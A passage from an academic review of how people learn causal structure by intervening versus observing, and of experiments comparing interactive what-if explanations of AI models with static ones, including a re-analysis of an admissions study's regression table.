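Lagnado and Sloman (2002), in *Learning Causal Structure*, look more closely at what goes wrong when people only watch. Their 33 students played engineers testing a rocket and chemists making a perfume. In the rocket version, high temperature caused high pressure, and high pressure caused a launch. Each link worked 80% of the time, and neither effect occurred without its cause. Students saw the results of 50 tests for one story and ran 50 tests themselves for the other, setting either the temperature or the pressure each time and seeing what happened to everything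 else. After each task, they picked one of five diagrams.

After watching, most students picked a diagram in which temperature and pressure each affected the launch but were not linked to each other. The records contradicted this. If the two had been independent, about 10 of the 50 tests would have combined low temperature with high pressure, and none did. The screen may have contributed to the mistake, since it showed temperature and pressure together and the launch only after a click.

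After running their own tests, students picked the correct chain more often than any other diagram, but their choices as a whole did not differ significantly from random picking. Their estimates of likelihoods improved more clearly. In this system, someone who knows the pressure learns nothing more about the launch from the temperature. After running tests, 19 of the 33 students gave estimates consistent with this, compared with 8 after watching.

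Students who intervened also made a new mistake. When they were asked how likely high pressure was when the temperature was low, the correct answer was zero, but their average answer was well above zero and close to how often they had seen the combination. Their own interventions had produced it, since the temperature was low about half the time when they set the pressure to high. Lagnado and Sloman note that the students may have taken the question to be about how often the two occurred together. If not, they were counting their own settings as evidence of how the rocket worked. Similarly, a user who has typed many odd combinations into a loan form could overestimate how common those combinations are among applicants.

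Lagnado and Sloman (2004) later asked why intervening helps. *The Advantage of Timely Intervention* reports four experiments with a causal chain. Once again, people who intervened chose the right structure more often than people who watched. The second and third experiments ruled out the explanation that the interveners had received better information. The fourth supported a simpler explanation, that people treat whatever changes just after they act as an effect of their action.

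That cue works well for a loan model, which always gives the same application the same score, but it is much less reliable for a chatbot whose replies vary by chance.

People can also learn causes just by watching when the system is simple. Deverett and Kemp (2012), in *Learning Deterministic Causal Networks from Observational Data*, showed 36 people sets of detectors that activated one another. The links always worked, only one detector at a time could activate by itself, and everything participants had seen stayed on the screen. For every three-detector network, the most common answer fitted the evidence. All 36 people identified both a structure in which one detector activated two others and one in which two detectors activated a third. Steyvers and colleagues had found that people had difficulty telling these two structures apart when links were unreliable.

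These conditions favored observers, because when a single detector activates by itself and the rest follow, it looks much the same as if someone had switched that detector on. The result suggests that people can learn a good deal from clean, one-at-a-time changes made by someone else. This is a reason not to assume that a static explanation showing such changes must be worse than a slider.

### Choosing the tests and receiving the results

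People who intervene differ from people who watch in at least two ways: they see different data, and they choose what to see. To separate the effects of these differences, psychologists use yoked controls, participants who see exactly the tests another participant chose.

One such experiment used four coloured lights, some of which had sensors that turned them on when another light came on. The sensors worked 80% of the time. Half of the 34 students pressed buttons to turn lights on, at least 25 times for each arrangement. They could also put a bucket over a light to take it out of the system, which let them hold one light off while switching on another. Each of the other students watched an animated scientist make the same moves as one of the button-pressers, with the same results. Everyone then answered 12 yes-or-no questions about which lights affected which.

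Across four arrangements, the students who chose their tests got all 12 answers right 54% of the time, compared with 29% for those who watched. A second experiment, with 48 students, tested whether pressing buttons had simply kept people more alert. This time the yoked group pressed the buttons too, following instructions on the screen. The gap remained, at 49% to 20%.

Some tests, such as turning on A with the bucket over B, separated one structure from another. For some arrangements, students who chose a larger share of these tests scored higher. Yoked students saw exactly the same share, but their scores showed no such relationship in any arrangement. They seem not to have recognised the evidence they needed when they saw it.

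A yoked student's tests also end when the chooser is satisfied, even though the yoked student may still be confused. The number of tests was unrelated to scores, which makes this explanation less likely. A third experiment avoided yoking by showing 24 students demonstrations planned by the experimenters. Each student learned the same arrangements twice, once from 40 tests in a sensible order and once from the same 40 tests in a jumbled order. They got everything right 85% of the time with the sensible order and 60% with the jumbled one. The 85% figure is far above what the choosers managed in the earlier experiments, although the third experiment used only two of the four arrangements and guaranteed that everyone saw the crucial tests. Students can evidently learn well from a well-planned demonstration without choosing the tests themselves.

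Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *Is it better to select or to receive?*, propose that yoked participants learn less because people choose tests that bear on their own current hypothesis, and someone with a different hypothesis gets less from the same results. In the box of lights, switching on B settles the question for someone deciding between the chain and the fork, but it is useless to someone wondering whether A affects B at all. Markant and Gureckis contrast this account with the more familiar idea that choosing raises motivation and attention.

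MacDonald and Frank's *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?* repeated an earlier experiment in which people learned to tell two kinds of item apart, this time using drawings of television antennas. The antennas varied in size and angle, and each received one of two channels. In the simpler version, the channel depended on whether one of these features was above or below a cut-off. Some of the 52 participants designed antennas and saw which channel each received, while the rest saw antennas that the computer had drawn at random. The designers were better at classifying new antennas by 0.73 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original experiment. Among the designers, those who tested antennas closer to the cut-off scored higher.

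A follow-up with 196 people added yoked participants, who did worse than the people whose antennas they saw. Markant and Gureckis had found no benefit from choosing in a harder version, where the channel depended on a combination of size and angle. MacDonald and Frank did find one, so it is unclear whether harder rules remove the advantage.

Other experiments have found no advantage to choosing one's own interventions. Lagnado and Sloman compared people who chose their interventions with people who carried out interventions on instruction. Both groups did equally badly, with fewer than 20% in either finding the right structure. A task that hard is unlikely to reveal a difference. *Children's Use of Interventions to Learn Causal Structure* (2016) provides a better counterexample. It reports that from the age of 6 or 7, children could use their own tests to identify a causal chain. The older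 ones chose more informative tests, and children who chose better tests were more likely to get the structure right. But in a second experiment, children who did not choose or carry out the tests did just as well. The quality of the tests was unrelated to these children's answers, which suggests that they were learning in some other way.

The order of the two kinds of learning also matters. In another experiment, MacDonald and Frank gave people one round of random antennas and one round of designing their own. People who started with the random ones improved more and later designed more informative antennas. According to MacDonald and Frank, an earlier review, *Self-Directed Learning* (Gureckis and Markant, 2012), ties the value of exploring to how well people understand the task at the start. A person who doesn't yet know which features could matter will choose poor tests, and some ready-made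 examples may be the quickest way to fix that.

### How people pick a test

Coenen and colleagues compared two accounts of how people choose. On the first, they pick the test with the highest expected information gain. On the second, they use positive tests, which means that they probe a case in which their hypothesis says the effect should occur. For a system of lights, Coenen and colleagues scored a test by the share of links that it could activate:

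PTS(a) = the largest value, over the structures in question, of (links downstream of a) ÷ (all links)

In the box of lights, switching on A could activate both links of the chain or both links of the fork, so it scores 1. Switching on B could activate one of the chain's two links, so it scores 0.5. Switching on C scores 0. A person who relies on positive tests will therefore prefer A, but they will learn nothing from it because they will see the same satisfying result whichever structure is true.

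The 105 participants worked through 27 problems online. Each problem showed a computer chip with three components and two wiring diagrams, one of which was correct. Participants could turn on components for as long as they liked, but each test cost them 10 cents of a possible $1 bonus. They used an average of 1.56 tests and chose the right diagram 87% of the time.

Neither account fitted their choices on its own. A mixture did:

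value of a test = θ × EIG + (1 − θ) × PTS

where θ is the weight that a person gives to information. For the box of lights with certain links, A is worth 1 − θ and B is worth (1 + θ)/2, so B comes out ahead once θ is above one third. Most participants fell somewhere between the extremes, and those with a higher θ were more accurate.

A second experiment, with 122 people, tested whether θ is a fixed trait. For half of them, positive tests worked poorly in the first 20 problems. An ideal learner who chose one positive test per problem would have picked the right diagram only 62% of the time, compared with 91% for the most informative test. For the others, the two methods were almost equally good (93% and 95%). Everyone then worked on the same set of problems, and the group for whom positive tests had worked poorly now relied more on information. A later article, *Strategies to intervene on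 causal systems are adaptively selected* (Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis, 2015), adds that time pressure has the opposite effect and pushes people towards positive tests. It concludes that people trade accuracy against effort. Positive tests are easier to think of, because they don't require working out what each rival hypothesis predicts.

Participants in these experiments had both diagrams in front of them, whereas people outside the laboratory have to come up with the alternatives themselves and remember earlier results. Bramley and colleagues let people run a series of tests on systems with unreliable links and paid them for learning the structure. The more successful participants acted as though they were trying to gain information, rather than to maximise their expected score or their chance of being right. They also seemed to forget much of the earlier evidence, but made up for it by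 staying close to the structures they had already drawn, which preserved some of what they had learned from the forgotten tests.

People also simplify by comparing fewer possibilities at a time. Markant, Settles and Gureckis, in *Self-directed learning favors local, rather than global, uncertainty*, found that people prefer tests that decide between two possibilities to tests that bear on all of them. These tests are less efficient, but each can still prove the person wrong.

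Young children can have a strong preference for positive tests. In the tasks for children, many switched on the first component, which would set everything moving whatever the structure was. Children aged 5 and 6 chose tests that were less informative than random ones would have been. People then use discriminating tests more as they move through adolescence, and this increase levels off in adulthood.

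### Discovery and direct instruction

Science teachers face a practical version of the same question when they decide whether to tell children how to run a fair experiment or let them work it out. Klahr and Nigam (2004) tested this with 112 American third- and fourth-graders, who used ramps to find out what makes a ball roll further. The children could change the steepness, the surface, the starting point and the ball, and were meant to learn to change one of these at a time while keeping the rest the same.

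One group watched a teacher set up good and bad comparisons and explain what was wrong with the bad ones. The other group kept designing experiments with the same ramps, without guidance. Afterwards, 77% of the taught children could reliably design fair comparisons, compared with 23% of the others. About a week later, the children judged posters of other children's science projects. Those who had mastered the skill did about equally well whether they had learned it from the teacher or by themselves, which is evidence against the belief that children understand something more deeply when they discover it themselves.

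Critics objected that a single session is too short for discovery to work. Dean and Kuhn (2007) followed fourth-graders for several months and found that one lesson had little lasting effect without practice, while repeated practice with problems was effective with or without the lesson. The two results are compatible, since a lesson teaches a method quickly and using the method over time seems to make the learning last.

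Later meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, suggest that people learn more from discovery when they have guidance. Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues (2011) combined 164 studies of children and adults. People who received explicit instruction learned more than people left to discover things unaided, by 0.38 standard deviations. But discovery with support, such as feedback or prompts to explain, did better than other forms of teaching by 0.30 standard deviations. Lazonder and Harmsen (2016) analysed 72 studies of learning by inquiry and found that guidance improved what people learned by about half a standard deviation. A form with 15 sliders and no suggestions is closer to unsupported discovery, though designers can easily add some support.

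Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) argue that teaching narrows the range of hypotheses children consider, which has both benefits and drawbacks. They gave preschoolers a toy with several hidden functions. Children whom an adult had deliberately taught one function explored the toy less and found fewer of the others. It was reasonable for these children to infer that the toy did nothing else, since a helpful teacher who knew about other functions would probably have shown them. An explanation that highlights three features of a loan model might have a similar effect on an applicant who assumes the bank has shown her everything important.

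Testing several possible causes at once can be faster than following the standard advice to change one thing at a time. Suppose a lamp has eight switches and only one works. Trying a single switch gives 0.54 bits of information, because it will probably do nothing, while turning on four at once gives a full bit. Halving the candidates each time finds the working switch in three tests, while trying them singly takes more than four on average. This strategy depends on knowing that only one switch works. If several matter, or if one cancels another, the result of a group test is hard to interpret, and changing one thing at a time is safer.

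### Wason's 2-4-6 task

The best-known evidence that people test their ideas badly comes from the psychologist Peter Wason. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover the rule. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and Wason said whether each one fitted. When they felt sure, they announced what they thought the rule was.

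The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Many students began with a narrower guess, such as "numbers that go up by two". They tried 8, 10, 12 and then perhaps 20, 22, 24, were told "yes" each time, and announced their rule with confidence. Only six of the 29 got it right at the first announcement. Testing a set such as 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because it fits the real rule but not theirs.

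Wason saw this as a failure to look for evidence against one's ideas, and many psychologists took it as a demonstration of confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987) disagreed in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. They pointed out that a positive test can fail, since someone who proposes 8, 10, 12 expects a "yes" but could hear "no". No positive test could fail in Wason's task because the rule happened to be broader than the one the students had in mind.

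Klayman and Ha's argument depends on how the set of cases where a person's hypothesis predicts an effect overlaps with the set where the effect actually occurs. A positive test uses a case from the first set, and a negative test uses a case from outside it.

| How the hypothesis relates to the truth | Can a positive test refute it? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow: it covers only some of the true cases | No | Yes |
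| Too broad: it covers all the true cases and others | Yes | No |
| Partly right: the two sets overlap | Yes | Yes |
| Entirely wrong: the two sets share nothing | Yes, every time | Yes |
| Correct: the two sets are the same | No | No |

The first row describes Wason's students. If a student had instead guessed "any increasing numbers" when the rule was "numbers that go up by two", a positive test such as 1, 2, 3 would have revealed the mistake by getting a "no". Negative tests could not have revealed it, since a set like 6, 4, 2 gets a "no" under both rules.

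In the overlapping case, both kinds of test can refute the hypothesis, but one may be much more likely to do so. Suppose an effect occurs in 10% of cases and the hypothesis also picks out 10%, but only half of these are right. A random positive test then has a 50% chance of exposing the error. A random negative test exposes it only if the effect occurs in the case tested. Such cases make up 5% of the total, and the test draws from the 90% that the hypothesis excludes, so the chance is 5 in 90, or about 6%. Klayman and Ha showed more generally that positive tests are more likely to expose an error when the effect is rare and the hypothesis picks out about as many cases as have the effect. Since many of the things people want to explain are rare, positive testing is often sensible.

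### Positive tests on a model

A hypothetical model labels hotel reviews as genuine or fake. It labels a review fake whenever the review contains a first-person word, such as "I", "my" or "we". After seeing a few examples, a user thinks the model reacts to mentions of family. To check, the user types "My wife loved the pool", "We brought our kids" and "I shared a room with my brother". The model labels all three fake, and the user is now fairly sure.

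Comparing the results before and after an edit doesn't prevent this mistake. If the user starts with "The pool was warm", which the model labels genuine, and adds "and my wife loved it", the label changes to fake. The added words caused the change, but they introduced both a family member and a first-person word, and the user attributes the change to the wrong one.

Testing the review "The pool was warm, and I loved it" would help, because the user's hypothesis predicts "genuine" and the model answers "fake". If the user considered the two explanations equally likely, this test would provide 1 bit of information and all the earlier ones 0. But the user has not thought of first-person words, so they have no reason to choose this review over thousands of others that don't mention a family.

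A positive test could also have worked. "Families will love the pool" mentions families without a first-person word, and the model would label it genuine. But people describing a hotel stay tend to write "my wife" and "our kids", so the positive tests that come to mind are all ones the model labels fake. Whether the hypothesis counts as too narrow therefore depends partly on which reviews the user thinks of writing.

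### Positive testing and confirmation bias

Confirmation bias means seeking or interpreting evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. The user with the hotel reviews doesn't necessarily have this bias. Someone who would have dropped the family idea at the first contrary result could have typed the same three reviews.

The experiments by Coenen and colleagues help distinguish positive testing as a shortcut from positive testing as a way to protect a belief. Participants were given two wiring diagrams that were equally likely to be right, and they still used positive tests. They can't have been protecting a belief, because they had no reason to prefer either diagram. They also used positive tests less once doing so stopped being useful, as one would expect of a shortcut.

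Positive testing can still preserve a false belief. In an experiment where people chose between two options, those told to optimise their choices kept picking the option they thought was better, so they learned little about the other. Those told to rule out alternatives tried the supposedly worse option and overcame their first impression. This difference in goals matters for what-if tools, because an applicant using sliders to get a loan has less reason to explore than an auditor does.

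Bias in reading the evidence is a separate problem, and it is hard to identify. Bramley and colleagues found that good learners favoured structures close to the ones they had already drawn. For someone who has forgotten most of the earlier tests, the last drawing is the best remaining record of them, and abandoning it after one surprising result would throw that evidence away. To an observer, keeping close to it can look like an unwillingness to change one's mind.

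Bias would be clearer if a user accepted every result without question until "I loved it" was labeled "fake", then dismissed that label as a glitch, or if they avoided a test because it might fail. Researchers couldn't detect either behavior from a list of the reviews the user typed. To diagnose confirmation bias, they also need to know what the user believed beforehand, what result they expected from each test and how they interpreted the answer.

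## Experiments comparing interactive with static explanations

Researchers have compared interactive and static explanations of AI models by letting one group change a model's inputs and giving another a fixed display. Both groups then answer questions about the model or make decisions with its help. An early study found that people who could change the inputs understood the model better, but later studies have mostly found smaller benefits or none. The studies are hard to compare because some tested what people knew about the model, others tested whether people made better decisions with its advice, and several mainly asked what people thought of the interface.

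### A clear gain with an admissions model

The early positive result comes from a 2019 study of graduate admissions by Cheng and colleagues. Their model was linear, meaning it added up fifteen weighted attributes without any interactions between them. It gave each applicant one of four decisions, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". They trained it on 100 invented applicants whom two of the researchers had sorted by hand.

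The researchers randomly assigned the 199 online participants to five groups. Two groups used interactive interfaces, where they could change any attribute of an applicant and see the new decision. Two used static interfaces, where they could only scroll through a fixed set of applicants and decisions. In each pair, one interface was a "white box" that included the chart of how the weighted attributes added up, and the other was a "black box" that showed only the decision. The fifth group, the control, saw only a list of the attributes. Participants had no time limit and earned a bonus for correct answers on the twelve-question quiz.

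The paper reports that people with interactive interfaces answered 2.06 more questions correctly than people with static ones and took 4.75 minutes longer. They also rated their own understanding 0.51 points higher on the seven-point scale. The researchers found no sign that the interfaces helped people with degrees or technical skills more than others. Trust in the model was about the same in all five groups.

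Sliders had a good chance of working here. The model had no interactions between attributes, so users could not be misled like the loan applicant who tested her savings while she had no job. The black-box static display was also a weak comparison. It showed 20 randomly chosen applicants, five for each decision, who could differ in many attributes at once. Users had to separate the effects of those differences, much as someone reading the bank's published records would.

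The paper isn't clear about whether the interface stayed on the screen during the quiz. It describes people exploring the interface and then completing a survey, but also refers to the time they spent using the interface to answer quiz questions. This matters for the questions about unnamed attributes, because someone with a working slider could look up the answers. That would show that the tool is useful, but not that the person had learned anything. The paper also gives only total scores, so readers can't tell whether interactive users did better on all the questions or mainly on those they could answer with a slider.

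### What the published table shows

The reported gain of 2.06 questions is probably somewhat too high. It comes from a regression, which estimates how much each interface feature adds to the score of a baseline group. That group should be the people who used the black-box static interface, which had neither sliders nor the chart. The regression's baseline score is 4.88.

A second regression in the same table compares each group with the control. It puts the control group at 4.63 and the black-box static group 0.55 higher, at 5.18. The baseline of 4.88 falls between these two averages, which suggests that it mixes the two groups:

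0.55 × 4.63 + 0.45 × 5.18 ≈ 4.88

The standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in each average, also suggest that the baseline combined more than one group, because they imply it contained nearly twice as many people as the control group alone. The paper doesn't mention combining groups, so this is an inference from the table, but it also fits the regressions for time and rated understanding.

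The second set of regressions gives these averages for the five groups:

| Interface | Questions right (of 12) | Minutes | Rated understanding (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (list of attributes) | 4.63 | 4.81 | 4.70 |
| Black-box static | 5.18 | 5.87 | 4.98 |
| White-box static | 5.97 | 7.52 | 5.00 |
| Black-box interactive | 6.94 | 10.04 | 5.34 |
| White-box interactive | 7.50 | 11.88 | 5.39 |

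The gain from interaction is therefore 1.76 questions without the chart (6.94 − 5.18) and 1.53 with it (7.50 − 5.97). Both gains are more than three times their approximate standard errors, so the main finding still holds. Interaction adds 4.17 minutes without the chart and 4.36 with it. The chart's advantage is 0.79 questions for static interfaces and 0.56 for interactive ones, less than the paper's figure of about one question.

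The evidence for a difference in rated understanding is weaker. The gaps between interactive and static are 0.36 and 0.39 points. Neither is clear on its own, though together they are borderline. The paper's text says that all four interfaces beat the control group on the quiz, but in its table the lead of 0.55 for the black-box static group, which browsed 20 decided applications, is not significant.

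Even the best group got only 7.50 of the 12 questions right. The published examples each have two to four possible answers, so guessing would get roughly four right. The control group therefore probably did not do much better than chance, and people with sliders and a chart still had much to learn about a fairly simple model.

### No gain with an insurance model

Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations*, got a different result with a model that sets car insurance prices. Their 80 participants, none of them experts in AI or insurance, advised a fictional customer. Everyone saw cards showing how much each fact about the customer raised or lowered her price. Half of the participants could also explore, and half, including some of the same people, got background information, such as an expert's comments on why insurers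 care about a feature.

Exploring meant re-sorting the cards and opening pages that showed Marianne's price, calculated in advance, for other values of one feature. For example, her price was €187.22 with her own car, €143.91 with a Citroën Saxo and €236.81 with a Mercedes. Participants could choose which feature to look at, but couldn't change two features at once or start from a different customer.

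People who could explore got 14.68 of 22 questions right on average, compared with 15.13 for people who couldn't. The difference was not significant, and exploring probably didn't raise scores by even one question. But people who could explore were more satisfied, with an average rating of 4.53 out of 6 compared with 4.11 (p = 0.03). Background information seemed more likely to improve understanding. People who had it scored 15.49, compared with 14.34 for people without it, though this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

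The quiz questions may explain much of the contrast with the admissions study. Participants judged statements as true or false. Some statements were about whether a feature affected Marianne's price or had a positive effect on it, and everyone could look up those answers on the basic cards during the quiz. Others were about whether a feature would probably affect someone else's price differently, which the extra pages couldn't show directly because all their prices were for Marianne. The explorers would have had a much better chance if the questions had been about what her price would be with a different car.

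Bove and colleagues say that interaction improved understanding but not satisfaction in the admissions study, while they found the opposite. As another reason for this contrast, they suggest that people may expect so little openness from insurers that any explanation pleases them. This could account for the higher satisfaction, but not for the lack of learning. Also, Cheng and colleagues measured trust rather than satisfaction, and someone can enjoy using an interface without trusting the model behind it.

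### Why knowing the model may not improve decisions

Suppose a loan officer knows the invented loan formula by heart. She can predict every output, but she can already see the output on her screen. To do better than the model, she also needs to know enough about borrowers to recognise when it is wrong. For example, she may know that the formula ignores savings when the applicant has no job, and know from experience that retired people with large savings usually repay. Together, these facts give her a good reason to overrule the model when it refuses such an applicant.

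Overruling the model at the wrong times is costly. For a yes-or-no decision, the accuracy of a person and a model together is

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

where p is the share of the model's predictions that are right, a is how often the person goes along with right predictions and b is how often they go along with wrong ones. Someone who always agrees with the model is right exactly as often as it is. If the model is right 68.4% of the time, a person who rejects 30% of its wrong predictions and 20% of its right ones will be right only 64.2% of the time. To beat this model, people must reject its wrong predictions more than twice as readily as its right ones.

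*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) reports an experiment with three tasks, each with 1,296 online participants. In the first, participants predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. In the second, they predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short biography and decided which of five professions the person had. One of the models in the experiment had an accuracy of 68.4%.

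Participants studied five or six examples and then made 20 predictions. Static help showed the model's prediction and used colours to mark which features or words counted for and against it. Interactive help also let participants change a defendant's details with sliders and menus, or delete words from a biography, and see the new prediction. It included a table of the model's weights as well. Some groups had interactive help throughout, some had it only while studying the examples, and a control group had no help.

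Interactive explanations did not make people's decisions significantly more accurate than static ones in any of the tasks, or make people less likely to follow wrong predictions. With 216 people in each group, the researchers had a good chance of detecting even small differences. Half of the test cases were unlike those the model was trained on, such as defendants younger than any in its training data. The model did worse on these cases, so people had more mistakes to catch, but the interactive sliders didn't help them here either.

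For defendants similar to those in the training data, participants in the pretrial release task who had sliders throughout agreed with the model significantly more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

Interviews with 15 people who tried early versions suggest how learning about a model can make decisions worse. The release model treated a violent offence as a sign that a defendant would comply. Liu and colleagues suggest that such defendants may behave carefully because the consequences of a violation are serious. One participant expected the opposite pattern. Such a person understands what the model does but may reject its accurate predictions because the rule seems wrong.

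The same interviews show that people given sliders don't always use them well. Some participants hardly touched them, while others used them so much that the session ran long. One participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Before the main experiment, the researchers added a video example and a reminder to use the controls.

### Knowledge or bias?

Liu and colleagues also asked participants which three features had most influenced their own predictions about defendants. In the reoffending task, participants with interactive help named race and sex more often than those with static help. In the release task, those with interactive help named age and type of offence more often and previous convictions less often. Liu and colleagues suggest that interactive explanations may reinforce people's existing biases.

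The evidence for this is weak, because the models also used race, sex and age. Someone who changed a defendant's race, saw the prediction change and later named race as an influence might have learned something true about the model. The researchers ranked the features' importance by how strongly each one was related to what defendants actually did, and that ranking could differ from the model's weights. Race was among the top three features in the reoffending task, as the researchers acknowledge.

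A questionnaire about the model could have helped separate these explanations. If participants with sliders had correctly described how race affected its predictions, that would have shown they had learned about the model, even if they then used that knowledge badly. If they had overestimated the effect of race after seeing it on the screen, the concern about bias would be stronger.

### Testing a classifier's prediction by changing where it looks

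In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) let people intervene on a step inside an image classifier. The classifier identifies a bird's species by finding 50 similar photographs and comparing small patches of the new picture with patches of those photographs. In the interactive version, users could choose which squares of a seven-by-seven grid the classifier used in the comparison. For example, the classifier mistook a cardinal for a summer tanager when it used only patches from the bird's body, but identified it correctly once the user included the beak.

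The 18 participants were mostly graduate students in machine learning. They made 1,400 decisions about whether to accept or reject the program's original answer, which was right for half of the pictures. They were correct 72.68% of the time with static explanations, which showed matching patches in five photographs, and 73.57% of the time when they could control the patches. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily have missed a benefit of several percentage points.

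Letting people choose the patches made little difference to how often they accepted right answers or rejected wrong ones. They accepted 85.21% of the right answers with static explanations and 86.79% with interactive ones. They rejected 60.13% of the wrong answers with static explanations and 59.39% with interactive ones. With both kinds, their main difficulty was noticing when the program was wrong.

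How people used the tests may explain why. If the program's answer stayed the same after they chose new patches, they tended to take this as a sign that it was right. When the unchanged answer was right, they made the correct decision 90.80% of the time, but when it was wrong, they rejected it only 52.55% of the time. An unchanged answer is more credible only if a wrong answer would probably have changed, and a program that consistently mistakes one species for another will often give the same wrong answer after the patches change. The pictures in these groups also differed in other ways, so the percentages don't prove that an unchanged answer caused people to accept it.

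Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of benefit. Most of the birds were large and clearly visible, so the program was usually already using the right part of the picture. For many of the pictures it got wrong, no choice of patches produced the right species. If these explanations are correct, an interface for directing the program's attention might help more with cluttered scenes or a better classifier.

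### Liking an interface and trusting a model

Ratings tend to favour interactive interfaces more than tests do. In both tasks about defendants, participants in the experiment by Liu and colleagues found the model's help more useful when it was interactive, although the interactivity did not improve their decisions. There was no such difference for biographies. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) reports average trust of 4.22 out of 5 for people who could query a loan model and 3.51 for people who saw only which features mattered. But the study had 15 participants, about four for each of four kinds of explanation, and didn't test what they knew about the model.

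It's also unclear whether more trust is a good thing. Participants in Sunny's study used two models, one about 90% accurate and one deliberately degraded to about 65%. They were more willing to accept even the worse model when they could follow its reasoning or challenge it. A good explanation of a model like that should probably lower trust.

People can also learn about a model without coming to trust it. In the admissions study, some participants objected to a machine making the final decision, and one wanted to make a case to an admissions officer in person. Knowing how the model weighs test scores does not answer either objection. Cheng and colleagues therefore had no reason to expect trust to rise with quiz scores, although they describe the result as surprising.

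Users can become more satisfied with an interface without learning more from it, because they notice whether they can get answers to the questions they think of but may not notice the questions they failed to ask. Without feedback on their beliefs, false conclusions also feel much the same to them as true ones.

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, describe a related problem, the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works better than they do. Their 306 participants first judged loan applications alone and could then revise their decisions after seeing a model's advice. Some explored the advice through a dashboard and others through a chat interface, and both interfaces offered a what-if tool and several other kinds of explanation. The chat interface brought limited improvements in understanding and trust.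 Users of both interfaces relied too much on the model, and those whose chat ran on a large language model relied on it even more.

A recent experiment on detecting cyberattacks against drones had similar results. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), the average rating for understanding was 3.78 with a chat interface and 3.68 with a dashboard. People with the chat interface agreed with the AI more often but were slightly less accurate. Both experiments compare ways of asking for explanations, so they can't isolate the effect of users running their own edits. But they suggest that making a what-if tool easier to talk to could increase people's confidence in the model without helping them catch its mistakes.

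### Should users make one edit at a time?

Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, looked more closely at what people find difficult about editing. Their 24 participants, who had varying knowledge of birds and machine learning, spent about two minutes exploring each mock-up of an explanation for a bird identification model. Some mock-ups were static. Others let people hide less important details, or showed the name or position of a part of the bird when they pointed at it. The what-if version let people change six parts of the bird, such as making a red wing blue, and see how the prediction and its explanation changed.

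Participants' ratings of how well each version helped them understand the model did not differ significantly. They generally preferred the version with labels that appeared on hover to the static and what-if versions. In interviews, 12 of the 24 described editing as overwhelming, yet 20 found it useful for understanding the model's reasoning. A tool can show people something new and still give them more than they can handle in two minutes. Six people used edits to clear up a misunderstanding of the static explanation, which is a more specific benefit than a general sense of understanding.

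Each of the six parts had two settings, so there were 64 possible birds. Eleven participants had trouble working out which of several simultaneous edits had caused a change. In 61 of the 72 trials with the what-if version, people dealt with this by making one edit, undoing it and trying another. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore suggest that designers might limit users to one edit at a time.

Allowing only single edits would make each result easier to interpret, but users would miss interactions like the one between savings and employment in the loan model. In the bird interface, this rule would allow the six single edits but exclude all 15 pairs. Users would lose nothing if the model were linear, but few image classifiers are that simple.

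A designer could instead let edits accumulate but allow only one new edit per step, and show the picture and prediction from just before it. Users would still know which edit caused each change in the prediction, and they could also test whether an edit's effect depends on earlier ones. Panigrahi and colleagues didn't test either design. They warn that people might keep editing until the explanation agrees with what they already believed, but they raise this as a concern for future research and don't report seeing it happen.

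### Extra time and extra information

When interactive users learn more, the reason may be that they spend more time, rather than that they run their own tests. In the admissions study, the five groups rank in the same order by time spent and by score. Compared with the control group, people with the black-box static interface got 0.55 more questions right in 1.06 extra minutes, or 0.52 per minute. People with the black-box interactive interface got 2.31 more right in 5.23 extra minutes, or 0.44 per minute. By this rough measure, interactive users learned more in total but not faster.

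Static users might not have caught up even if they had stayed longer. They were free to continue and chose to stop, perhaps because they had little left to learn from the same 20 applicants. A tool that keeps people interested for an extra four minutes may be valuable in practice, but the experiment can't show that four minutes of moving sliders is better than four more minutes with a good chart. Extra time is also not enough by itself. In the study by Liu and colleagues, participants in the interactive groups took 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others, but their decisions were no better.

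The interactive groups also saw more information than the static groups. In the admissions study, the black-box interactive group could see the model's decision on any applicant they invented, while the static group saw decisions on 20 applicants. In the bird experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, interactive users saw about three predictions per picture, with new matching photographs each time, and static users saw one. Liu and colleagues gave their interactive groups a table of weights that the static groups never saw. If any of these interactive groups had done better, the extra information could have been the reason, even if users hadn't chosen it themselves.

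Content can help without any interaction. In an experiment by Röber and colleagues, ranges helped people estimating house prices. Extra information doesn't always favour the interactive group, because it can also be a burden. In a study by Panigrahi and colleagues, participants rated the what-if version as containing significantly more information than any other version, and half of them found it overwhelming.

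For the admissions model, a static display could have given people the same information as the sliders. A list of the fifteen weights and the three cut-offs between the four decisions would be enough to answer every question on the quiz. People might still learn less from the list, because they would have to do the arithmetic themselves and decide which parts matter. To detect such an effect of presentation, researchers have to give both groups the same content, as at least one experiment has tried to do.

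## Experiments that separate control from information

To separate control from information, an experiment could let a loan applicant try twenty applications with sliders, then give someone else a printed list of those applications and their scores. If the second person learned just as much, choosing the tests would have added nothing beyond the information.

This matters to designers because a printed list is cheaper than an interactive tool and reaches people who would never use one. Most comparisons of interactive and static explanations don't include such a list. To fill this gap, Kölmel and colleagues gave every participant access to the same kind of examples and varied who controlled the settings that produced them.

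### Fixed, random and chosen settings

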